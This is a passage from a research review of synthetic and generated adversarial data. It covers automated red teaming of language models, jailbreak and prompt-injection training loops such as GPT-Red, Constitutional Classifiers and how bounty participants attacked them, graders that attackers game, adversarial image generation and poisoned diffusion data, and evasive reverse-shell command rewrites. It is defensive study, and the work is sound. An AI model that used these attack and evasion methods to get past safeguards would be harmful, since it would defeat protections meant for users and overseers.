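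A few studies are more directly relevant to security. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) includes an attacker who manipulates which outputs enter the next round of training, and adding real data only partly undid the damage. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang repeatedly trained language models to match their own answers to prompts that included an extra harmless remark. In one setting, Qwen3 14B went from complying with 31% of harmful requests to complying with 97%, while its performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact.

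## Generated attack prompts as training data for language models' safeguards

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to an image. Swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the same harmful request can be written in another language, placed inside a story or spread over several messages. Nobody can list the permitted inputs and search them for the worst one, as projected gradient descent roughly does for images. Developers therefore need many varied examples of misuse to train language models' safeguards.

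Most of these examples are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is usually an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows it instead of the user's instructions. Developers call the search for vulnerabilities to these attacks red teaming.

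Writing attack prompts by hand is slow. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, came with a dataset of 38,961 attacks written by people. In another project that year, a language model wrote 500,000 test questions.

### Questions written to fool a reading model

An early test of generated attacks concerned reading comprehension, where a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. Paid workers had already written 30,000 questions designed to fool such models. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, used them to produce many more:

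1. Choose passages from Wikipedia.
2. Have a model mark phrases in each passage that could be the answer to a question.
3. Have a language model trained on human-written questions, including the adversarial ones, write a question for each phrase.
4. Put each question to six question-answering models. If at least five give the intended answer, keep it as the label. Otherwise, use an answer that at least two of them share, and discard the question if no two agree.

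In small samples, generators trained only on adversarial questions wrote a question that didn't match its intended answer 17% to 30% of the time. The last step, relabelling, raised the F1 score of a model trained only on synthetic questions from 45.4 to 57.6 on one adversarial test set. (F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, out of 100.) A model trained on human-written questions scored 65.3.

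The best results came from training on synthetic questions first and human-written ones afterwards. Bartolo and colleagues then randomly assigned paid workers to different models and offered a bonus for every valid question that a model got wrong.

| Training data | F1 on the hardest adversarial test set | Questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written questions, ordinary and adversarial | 53.1 | 17.6% |
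| The same plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same plus 1.5 million more synthetic questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Adding the extra 1.5 million questions hardly changed the model's score on the fixed test set, but people fooled the model more often. Some of that difference may be chance. Still, a developer who looked only at the fixed test would have seen no reason to prefer the smaller set of questions.

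### One model attacks another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the search for harmful replies. One language model writes questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier scores each answer. The target was a chatbot version of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. Of 500,000 questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew a reply that the classifier labeled offensive.

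They then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model for questions that drew offensive replies and penalize it for drifting too far from its starting point. Under the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions drew offensive replies, but 78% contained the same word. The model exploited the same weakness repeatedly, much as a GAN can collapse into producing a few types of image. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human attackers.

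Generated and human-written questions exposed slightly different problems. About 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the generated ones, so the generated set was better for finding inoffensive questions that led to bad responses.

Perez and colleagues only proposed the final step, training the target on its failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes training Llama 2-chat 7B, a 2023 model, this way. Training on generated attacks made the model safer, even against attacks outside the generated set, and lowered its helpfulness score by 0.5%. The training set contained only attacks, which probably explains the small loss.

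### Attackers and defenders that train together

A fixed set of attacks loses its value as the target learns to resist them. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI describe a loop in which the attacker keeps learning too. They call it the largest safety training run that anyone has documented for a language model. One round works like this:

1. Take an ordinary task, such as handling email or editing code, and pick one of several defender models.
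2. Choose a single place where the attacker may write, such as the body of one email, and give it a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender and submit one.
4. Reject any attack that breaks these limits, with a reward of zero.
5. Have the defender carry out the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the task.
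6. Update both models.

Because the defender must also finish the task, it can't earn a full reward by refusing everything. In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Gopher had in 2022. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more varied attacks. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders that faced a learning attacker became more robust than defenders that faced a fixed one.

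OpenAI used the generated attacks to train GPT-5.6, then its latest model. To test whether the gains extended to attacks and tasks outside its training, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole collections of tasks out of training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these held-out groups, and up to 89% in one. When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from a 2025 public challenge, under 4% of attempts succeeded. After the team corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every human-written attack from that challenge.

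The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 against earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. The under-4% figure comes from an attacker that could adapt its drafts, but GPT-5.6 had trained on that same attacker's attacks. The held-out coding tasks are probably the best guide to how well the protection works in unfamiliar situations, and it was far from complete on those tasks.

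### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers leave the language model as it is and put trained filters around it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field such as chemical weapons. They made the training data as follows:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.
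2. Have a model without safety training write requests in all of these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Remove any refusals it produces by accident.
3. Translate and rephrase the examples, and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, alone and in combination.
4. Add a pool of harmless text from contractors.

An input filter reads the user's request, and an output filter scores the answer as it appears, so that it can stop the answer partway. If $t_{1:T}$ is an answer of $T$ tokens and $y$ is 1 when the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, the output filter trains on the loss

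$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

The sum penalises the filter after every token for the gap between its estimate $p$ and the label of the full answer. The first term trains the filter to predict the next token, which helps preserve its existing language ability. During training, $p$ shifts from the score at the current token to the highest score so far, because the filter can't undo stopping an answer.

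When the team left out the examples generated from the harmless categories, robustness fell by more than 40%, even though the pool of harmless text stayed in. Examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless text teach a filter to separate dangerous chemistry from chemistry in general, instead of using the topic as a shortcut.

### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Their best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions, using several attacks.

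However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team therefore trained a second version for chemical weapons, with more training data, more kinds of rephrasing and many more harmless categories. In automated tests, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% with safety training alone to under 5% with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

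Wrong refusals were more common for questions close to the forbidden subject. The filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness.

The two tests covered different versions of the system, so the results don't show that either version would pass both. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. Those attacks included 5,681 attempts built with techniques absent from the input filter's training data. Some of these techniques also produced garbled answers, which Sharma and colleagues think were easier for the output filter to detect.

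### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only when read with the question. Each filter examined too little of the conversation to catch these attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues addressed this with an exchange classifier, a single filter that checks the request and the answer together. It performed well when trained on the same generated examples as the input filter, so the earlier gap was due at least partly to how much of the exchange each filter received. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check the answers, which may account for some of the gain.

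To save computation, the final system first screens every conversation with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. The probe learns from whole conversations labelled harmful or harmless, and its loss gives most weight to the tokens where it is most confident of harm. This keeps it from learning to flag the harmless opening of a conversation that turns harmful later. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a full classifier, and the final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

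The table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost of the filters | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
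| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight questions. Unlike the system people attacked in the 2025 tests, this one both needs little compute and rarely refuses ordinary requests.

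The ranking by robustness is less certain than the savings because it depends on counts of 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12% chance of revealing one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains little of that drop.

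Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with much effort and automated tools. Attacks of this kind often make the model less capable. Two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The wide gap between these results suggests that better attacks could reduce accuracy less.

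### What the generated examples miss

A generator covers the subjects named in its prompt and those its training made likely. Perez and colleagues warn that a biased generator will write few questions about some groups and topics, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to reach the rare ones. More samples can't help with a kind of harm that nobody thought to include. For instance, the second version of the Constitutional Classifiers was trained to block only content about chemical weapons, so it would let through a request about robbing a bank.

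Whether training on known attacks protects against new ones seems to depend on how varied the training set is. Sharma and colleagues turned to filters after finding in preliminary experiments that a model trained on successful attacks in ordinary text remained vulnerable in settings such as code. Wallace and colleagues likewise argue that defences trained on small attack collections learn particular patterns and so fail against an attacker who adapts. The protection from their own much larger and more varied set carried over only partly to coding tasks. Sharma and colleagues' filters became more robust with more generated data and more ways of rephrasing it, but Cunningham and colleagues' probe did as well with a quarter of the available examples as with all of them.

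Developers can also add training examples after an attack succeeds. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak that led to an earlier US export restriction in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the known jailbreak, and the block rate would be different for other techniques.

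### How a judge's errors spread

The judge's output determines which answers count as failures, so its mistakes become training labels. The target isn't trained to avoid a harmful answer that the judge misses, and it may learn to refuse innocent questions if the judge flags harmless answers.

False alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare. Suppose 37 of 1,000 answers are harmful, matching the 3.7% rate reported by Perez and colleagues, and a judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 33 real failures and 48 false ones. Training the attacker on this judge's scores would make the problem worse, because the attacker earns the same reward for triggering a false alarm as for getting a harmful answer from the target. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), a polite reply about whether cats can be friends received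 a toxicity score of 0.99 and so counted as a success for the attacker.

People also exploit automatic graders. In Anthropic's 2025 test, many of the highest-scoring reports came from participants who got very long answers or asked innocent-sounding versions of the questions. The grader gave these answers more credit than their content deserved.

Generating more data doesn't average out such errors if they are all in the same direction. Ahmad (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kept a set of answers about videos fixed and changed only the examples in the judge's instructions. When most examples showed accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 30 percentage points on one test and 20 on another. Examples that leaned towards rejection caused no matching drop. Ahmad did not study safety, but a safety judge with this fault would pass harmful answers, so they would never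 reach the training set.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that judges can also be biased by an answer's length and style, and can prefer answers from related models. It notes that refusals often look different from other answers, so a judge may respond to the format. The preference for related models is also a risk when a developer uses one model family to write, answer and judge the attacks. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that biases remain common even in recent large models, and that special training reduces but does not remove them.

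Retraining can also hide the problem. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), researchers trained a small Llama model on biased answers that a judge had scored highly. The same judge gave the retrained model's answers higher scores, 8.26 after 10 biased examples and 8.46 after 50. Training on clean examples instead led to even higher scores, but a developer who saw only the rising score would not have known that the training examples were biased.

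Using several judges can help if they make different mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains an attacker, a defender and a judge together, and takes the judge's training labels from a majority vote of several experts. If three experts each err 10% of the time, their majority errs only 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% when they all make the same errors. Bartolo and colleagues' six models differed only in their random starting points, so they probably shared many errors.

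Some tasks need no judgement of this sort. For example, Wallace and colleagues could use a program to check whether a defender had revealed a secret number. But for jailbreaks, they had to score answers against written criteria, which leaves more room for bias.

### Which side gains more

Attackers can run the same loop against a model they want to misuse. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) shows that even an ordinary safety-trained model can learn to generate attacks for goals that were not included in its training.

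In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared the advantages of attackers and developers. An attacker needs only one success, may think of a harm that the developer overlooked, and can often reuse an attack from another model. The developer can test without query limits, can inspect the model and its training data, knows details that outsiders don't, and can fix weaknesses before release.

In the GPT-Red experiments, later versions of the attacker were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, old or new. Attacks saved from GPT-Red's training succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, so older models that get no further training may become easier to attack. Yet GPT-Red's success rate in the challenge scenarios fell with each new OpenAI model. Developers seem to gain more when they control both the attacker and the defender and keep retraining.

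That comparison favors the defender, because GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red, which had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A fairer test would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, with the computing budget of a capable outsider, and measure how many queries it needs per successful attack. Experts broke Anthropic's two-stage system using automated tools and without control over its training, which suggests that a determined outsider can still break such safeguards with considerable effort.

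### Synthetic data as a governance tool

Governments and companies could also regulate how developers make and use synthetic data. Some existing proposals would control AI by tracking data as it passes between suppliers, processors and developers. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy (2025) point out that a developer that generates its own data does all three jobs, which leaves little for an outsider to track.

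They pair three risks with three remedies, each of which also uses synthetic data:

| Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors mass-produce data that misleads models | Generate attacks and train models to withstand them |
| Repeated training on a model's own output builds up hidden biases | Generate extra examples of under-represented cases |
| Models lose touch with real human language and values | Generate text that reflects chosen values |

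The evidence is strongest for adversarial training, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced attack success with generated examples. Thakur and Hausenloy acknowledge its limits, including incomplete threat models and feedback loops that drift towards unrealistic attacks. Adversarial training also addresses only part of the risk, because teaching a model to resist malicious prompts doesn't remove poisoned examples from a training set, and generated text can carry traits that a reader wouldn't notice.

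The third pairing has a similar weakness. Replacing web text with a laboratory's curated text could widen the distance from real human language that it is meant to reduce. It would also give the developer more control over the values a model learns, and Thakur and Hausenloy recognise that people will disagree about which values to choose. They propose these mechanisms without testing them.

Regulators could inspect a constitution like Anthropic's, which states in plain language what a filter should block and allow, without access to millions of training examples. They would still need to test the filter itself. Anthropic's list of harmless topics included many ordinary areas of chemistry, but the filter trained on it still blocked about a quarter of the hardest chemistry questions.

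## Generative models that produce adversarial inputs

Attackers can use image generators to create adversarial inputs, much as they use language models to write jailbreaks. They can generate a new picture that people recognise but the classifier gets wrong, instead of slightly altering a photograph.

### New images instead of altered ones

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, called these pictures unrestricted adversarial examples. If $o(x)$ is the label people would give an image $x$ and $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer, the full set is

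$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\},$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ contains every image that looks realistic to people. Ordinary adversarial examples belong to this set too. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. An attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on a real sign. An unrestricted attacker can manufacture a new sign, with a different font or size, that people recognise and a car's classifier does not.

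Adversarial training may not help against generated adversarial images. It makes a classifier's predictions stable only near its training images, and a generated image can be far from all of them. For example, moving a handwritten digit two pixels sideways turns some black pixels white, which far exceeds the usual limit on how much a pixel can change, but the digit stays the same.

A generator turns a list of $m$ random numbers $z$ into an image $g(z,y)$ of class $y$. Song and colleagues assume that the classifier's score is roughly linear in $z$, so $s(g(z,y)) \approx w^\top z + b$. If an attacker moves each number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that favours the wrong class, the score changes by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. When $m$ is large, these small shifts can add up to a wrong answer, while the generator keeps the image realistic.

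To find such a $z$, Song and colleagues trained a GAN that draws a requested class and searched for inputs that minimise

$$-\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z,y)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\} - \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid g(z,y)).$$

The term with $f$ pushes the attacked classifier towards the wrong class. The sum keeps $z$ near a random starting point $z^0$, so that repeated searches don't all find the same picture. The term with $c$, a separate classifier trained along with the GAN, favours images that still show the intended class.

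Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which use a mathematical proof to limit how often small changes to an image can fool the classifier. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and changes of up to 0.1, no attack could succeed on more than 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. For each classifier, they generated 1,000 images per digit that fooled it, then had five paid workers label every image. The majority of workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. The proofs are still valid because they only cover small changes to existing images.

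The same method also worked against adversarially trained classifiers:

| Task | Success of small pixel changes | Generated attacks that people labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Gender in face photographs (CelebA) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The two kinds of attack were allowed different changes, and the generated attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer, while any wrong answer counted for the pixel attacks. The last column also appears to count only images that had already fooled the classifier, so it measures agreement among people more than the difficulty of the search.

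These attacks did not work well on other classifiers. An ordinarily trained network with the same architecture still classified 95.1% of the MNIST images correctly. An attacker would therefore have needed access to the target or a close copy.

### Steering a diffusion model

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *AdvDiffuser*, replaced the GAN with a diffusion model that had already finished training. Their method adds an attack to each denoising step:

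1. Remove a little of the noise, as usual.
2. Use projected gradient descent to change the partly denoised image so that the classifier's error rises. The permitted change shrinks as the noise does.
3. Repeat until the image is finished. Later denoising steps remove conspicuous traces of the attack but leave enough of it to fool the classifier.

The method can also start from a photograph. It then protects the main object, using a map of the regions that most influenced the classifier's output, so most of the changes fall on the background.

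On CelebA, the from-scratch version fooled an adversarially trained gender classifier 99.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for Song and colleagues' method. Its faces also had a better FID, 8.4 against 15.6. But people had checked the images used to calculate the 91.1% rate, while Chen and colleagues relied on automatic measures of realism.

The photograph-based version also worked against networks trained on generated images. One CIFAR-10 network trained on DDPM images had an accuracy of 80.42% under the best known attack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, but 11.77% under AdvDiffuser. For a similar network trained with extra photographs, accuracy fell from 82.32% to 9.81%. The paper's table labels these figures attack success rates, but an undefended network scores 0.27%, so they must be accuracies. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained network's accuracy was 38.1% under small pixel changes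 and 0.5% under AdvDiffuser.

### Deceptive diffusion

AdvDiffuser needs the classifier's gradient for every image it makes. *Deceptive Diffusion* moves the attack into the generator's training data, so that ordinary sampling then produces misclassified images in any quantity. The experiment used the handwritten digits of MNIST:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, which reached 99.02% accuracy on test images.
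2. Attack all 60,000 training images with PGD under an $\ell_2$ limit of 2, the length of a change that turns four black pixels white. This changed the classifier's answer for 86.5% of them, or 51,918 images.
3. Train a diffusion model on those 51,918 images with their original labels. An altered 3 that the classifier calls an 8 keeps the label 3.
4. Request new digits from the diffusion model, with no further attack.

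The classifier got 93.6% of 1,000 new images wrong, including all 100 nines. When the diffusion model had trained on clean digits instead, the error rate was 0.5%. The generator also reproduced the original attack's pattern of mistakes, although its training data never included the classifier's wrong answers. For each digit, the correlation between the two patterns of answers was between 0.79 and 0.98.

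Someone could create such a generator by accident. The researchers replaced 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the clean training images with attacked versions and trained a diffusion model on each mixture. The classifier's accuracy on the outputs fell roughly in proportion to the share of attacked images. A developer who unknowingly collected a dataset with 20% attacked images would get a generator whose outputs fool the classifier about a fifth of the time. The labels are correct, so checking them would not reveal the problem. Running a classifier on the outputs would reveal it only if the attacker had targeted that classifier.

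Nobody has shown that this works beyond small images of digits. The experiment used one ordinary classifier both to create the attacks and to judge the results. It contaminated at least 20% of the data in every test, which is a lot for an attacker to plant. No people labelled the generated digits, so some of the 93.6% may be badly drawn rather than deceptive.

Gowal and colleagues set conditions for training on generated images, one of which is that the images should rarely be adversarial to the model that labels them. A contaminated generator would break this condition. If the fooled classifier assigned the pseudo-labels, the next model would learn to classify a picture of a 3 as an 8. Using the requested class as the label, as Wang and colleagues did, would avoid this error and make the same pictures correctly labelled adversarial examples.

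### Attacks that carry over to other classifiers

*AdvDiff* (2023) showed that attackers can steer any pre-trained diffusion model that generates images of a requested class. But *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering by one classifier's gradient often produces an image that barely differs from the unsteered version. The result is in effect an ordinary adversarial example based on a generated image instead of a photograph.

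Collins and colleagues imitated the mistakes that classifiers make on real, unaltered photographs. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the ocean may fail on a shark lying on sand. Different classifiers often learn the same shortcuts from similar data, so they make the same mistakes. Defences against small pixel changes don't remove these shortcuts.

Their method therefore adds features of the wrong class to the picture. At each step, the generator removes the noise estimate

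$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y + \mu\,\rho\,v_{y\cap\tilde y} - s\,\beta_t\,g.$$

Here $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the model's estimate when no class is requested, and $\beta_t$ is the noise level. If the intended class $y$ is a burger and the wrong class $\tilde y$ is a banana, $v_y$ steers towards burgers and $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ towards pictures with both. The gradient $g$ steers towards images that the attacked classifier labels "banana". The constants $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ set the strengths, and $\mu$, set to 0.2, controls how much of the steering goes towards the combination. To compute $g$, Collins and colleagues average the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the image, because small adversarial pixel changes often fail after a crop or rotation.

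The table shows how often ImageNet classifiers failed on attacks computed with an ordinary ResNet-50. The NatADiff and gradient-only attacks both targeted a wrong class similar to the intended one.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet | Adversarially trained Inception | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (photographs) | 5.3% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% | 10.5% |
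| AutoAttack | 100% | 3.9% | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| Diffusion steered by the gradient only | 99.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% | 29.7% |
| NatADiff | 99.3% | 65.3% | 66.8% | 45.3% |

PGD and AutoAttack barely raised the other classifiers' error rates above their rates on photographs. NatADiff fooled the adversarially trained models about two thirds of the time without using their gradients.

Some of that success may not be due to the attack. Gradient steering changes pictures only slightly, yet the adversarially trained models failed on about 40% of them. These models may also misclassify many of Stable Diffusion's ordinary pictures, so unsteered pictures would be a fairer baseline than photographs. The success rates are also accurate only if each picture still shows the intended class, and a person might reasonably call a mixture of a burger and a banana by either name.

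### Whether people still see the intended class

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* that strong attacks can damage the main object. They adapted NatADiff to a newer generator and to pictures of particular objects, such as a specific toy. An automatic detector found the object in both the clean and the attacked picture in only 68% of pairs. When the steering was strong enough to succeed 98.83% of the time, this fell to 51%. The original NatADiff may do better, since it wasn't designed to preserve a particular object.

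Their solution is to add a second, less prominent object, which they call a carrier. Their method scales each steering step to a fixed overall size, so changes to the carrier leave less for the main object. If $g_S$, $g_C$ and $g_R$ are the parts of the gradient for the main object, the carrier and everything else, the main object's share is

$$\frac{\lVert g_S\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert g_S\rVert^2 + \lVert g_C\rVert^2 + \lVert g_R\rVert^2}}.$$

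With lengths of 3, 4 and 0, the carrier reduces this share from 1 to 0.6.

Three people labelled each of 5,400 attacked pictures, choosing the main subject from four options that included the attacker's target class. The majority chose the intended subject in all but two pictures. But the 5,400 include pictures that failed to fool the classifier, a ResNet-50 that Jiang and colleagues do not describe as adversarially trained. In a third of the pictures, the carrier was also meant to be a real example of the target class. A classifier that answers "tennis ball" for a dog beside a tennis ball has picked the less prominent object, but that object is really in the picture. These carriers also accounted for most of the success on other classifiers. The target class appeared among their top five answers 34% to 55% of the time with such a carrier, compared with 3% to 7% when the carrier belonged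 to another class and had no added target features.

People may recognise a picture's subject and still notice that someone has altered it. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, had 346 participants rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Three of the six attacks used diffusion models to alter photographs, and the target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50:

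| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average rating, attacked pictures | Average rating, real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

Attacked pictures had to score within 0.2 points of real ones to pass as unmodified, and none of the attacks came close. The most convincing attack also fooled the classifier least often. Adversarial training may therefore force some attackers to make more visible changes, even when they ignore the pixel limit.

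The study by Fazlija and colleagues weakens the evidence for AdvDiffuser's realism. Overall, the automatic measures they tried, including one closely related to FID, gave the best score to a recolouring attack that participants found the most obvious. However, the study did not include pictures generated from scratch, and visible changes matter only if a person looks at the picture.

Pan, Chen and Zhang (2025) argue in *DiffAdvMAP* that earlier diffusion attacks each suit only particular conditions, and they propose a single framework to cover several.

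### Training on generated attacks

Defenders can add these pictures to their training data with the correct labels. *Deceptive Diffusion* proposes this, especially for rare classes that have few real examples to attack, but does not test it.

Early results depended on how the pictures were made. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues report that training on pictures made with Song and colleagues' method lowered accuracy on clean pictures. They think the search spoils the pictures by requiring two classifiers to disagree. Their own method uses StyleGAN, which has separate controls for broad features, such as camera angle, and for fine detail. They adjust a few of these controls at a time until the classifier fails, usually within 2 to 10 steps, and then train on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. They report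 higher clean accuracy and better resistance to recolouring, distortion and small pixel changes, none of which they had used in training.

Chen and colleagues had more mixed results when they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on AdvDiffuser's pictures. The table compares two of these classifiers with one trained on ordinary $\ell_2$ attacks:

| Test | Trained on altered photographs | Trained on images from scratch | Trained on $\ell_2$ attacks |
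|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8% | 61.2% | 90.2% |
| $\ell_\infty$ limit 8/255 | 8.0% | 22.8% | 33.4% |
| $\ell_2$ limit 1 | 7.8% | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| Attack through JPEG compression | 3.0% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Recolouring | 39.0% | 34.4% | 38.0% |
| Perceptual attack | 35.6% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| Spatial distortion | 1.5% | 6.8% | 0.4% |

The clearest gain was against the perceptual attack, which uses another network to limit how different the picture looks. Training on images generated from scratch also helped against JPEG attacks and distortion, but it lowered clean accuracy by 29 points. Both classifiers did worse than the $\ell_2$-trained one against small pixel changes. A third classifier, trained on both kinds of picture, mostly scored between the other two.

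Neither team reports whether the protection extends to attacks from a different generator. It may not, because the robustness that Gowal and colleagues' network learned from BigGAN images carried over poorly to photographs. A direct test would be to train a classifier on AdvDiffuser's images, attack it with NatADiff and a GAN, and have people check the labels of all the images.

### Commands that still have to run

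Attacks on security software have an extra constraint, because a malicious program or command has to keep working after the attacker changes it. *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells* (Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) studies commands that create a reverse shell, a connection from a compromised computer that lets an attacker control the computer. Attackers can build a reverse shell from tools already on the computer, so the detector has to recognise it from the logged command line.

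Real examples are scarce, so the team generated more. Their generator fills in templates and involves no neural network:

1. Security experts write templates of known attacks, with gaps for details such as addresses and file names.
2. A program fills the gaps with random values or values from the network's ordinary commands.
3. The detector trains on these attacks and a similar number of harmless commands, which came from a company network of about 50,000 Linux machines.

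They used 70% of the templates for training and the rest for testing. They then measured how many attacks each detector caught when limited to one false alarm per 100,000 harmless commands. At that rate, the network's 12 million daily events would still produce about 120 false alarms.

A detector based on boosted decision trees caught 7.12% of attacks after training on one default version of each template. Repeating those examples until there were as many attacks as harmless commands raised this only to 7.75%. When trained on the generated variants, the detector caught 99.94%, so variety mattered far more than number. The choice of model also mattered, since a random forest trained on the same generated data caught 84.07%, and one transformer caught none.

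The 99.94% figure is less certain than it looks. With about 235,000 harmless commands in the test set, the limit allowed only two false alarms, so one unusual command could noticeably change the result. The test attacks also came from the same collection of expert templates as the training attacks.

Trizna and colleagues then changed the test attacks in ways meant to keep them working. They added harmless text, rewrote parts of the commands in equivalent forms, or did both. They assumed the attacker could not see the detector's scores. The decision trees maintained at least 93% accuracy against the added text, but rewriting reduced their detection rate and that of a convolutional network to 0%. With both changes at full strength, the best of four detectors caught only 39% of the attacks.

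Adversarial training on altered commands restored detection in all four, and training on both kinds of change did so without reducing detection of the original attacks. Before this training, the decision trees relied heavily on a few fragments typical of network addresses, which an attacker can write differently. Afterward, they relied more on signs of normal activity.

Trizna and colleagues acknowledge that rewrites missing from the training data could still evade the detectors, but they argue that the rules of the command language allow few such rewrites. No comparable rules limit the images an attacker might generate to fool an image classifier.

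## Copying a model with generated queries

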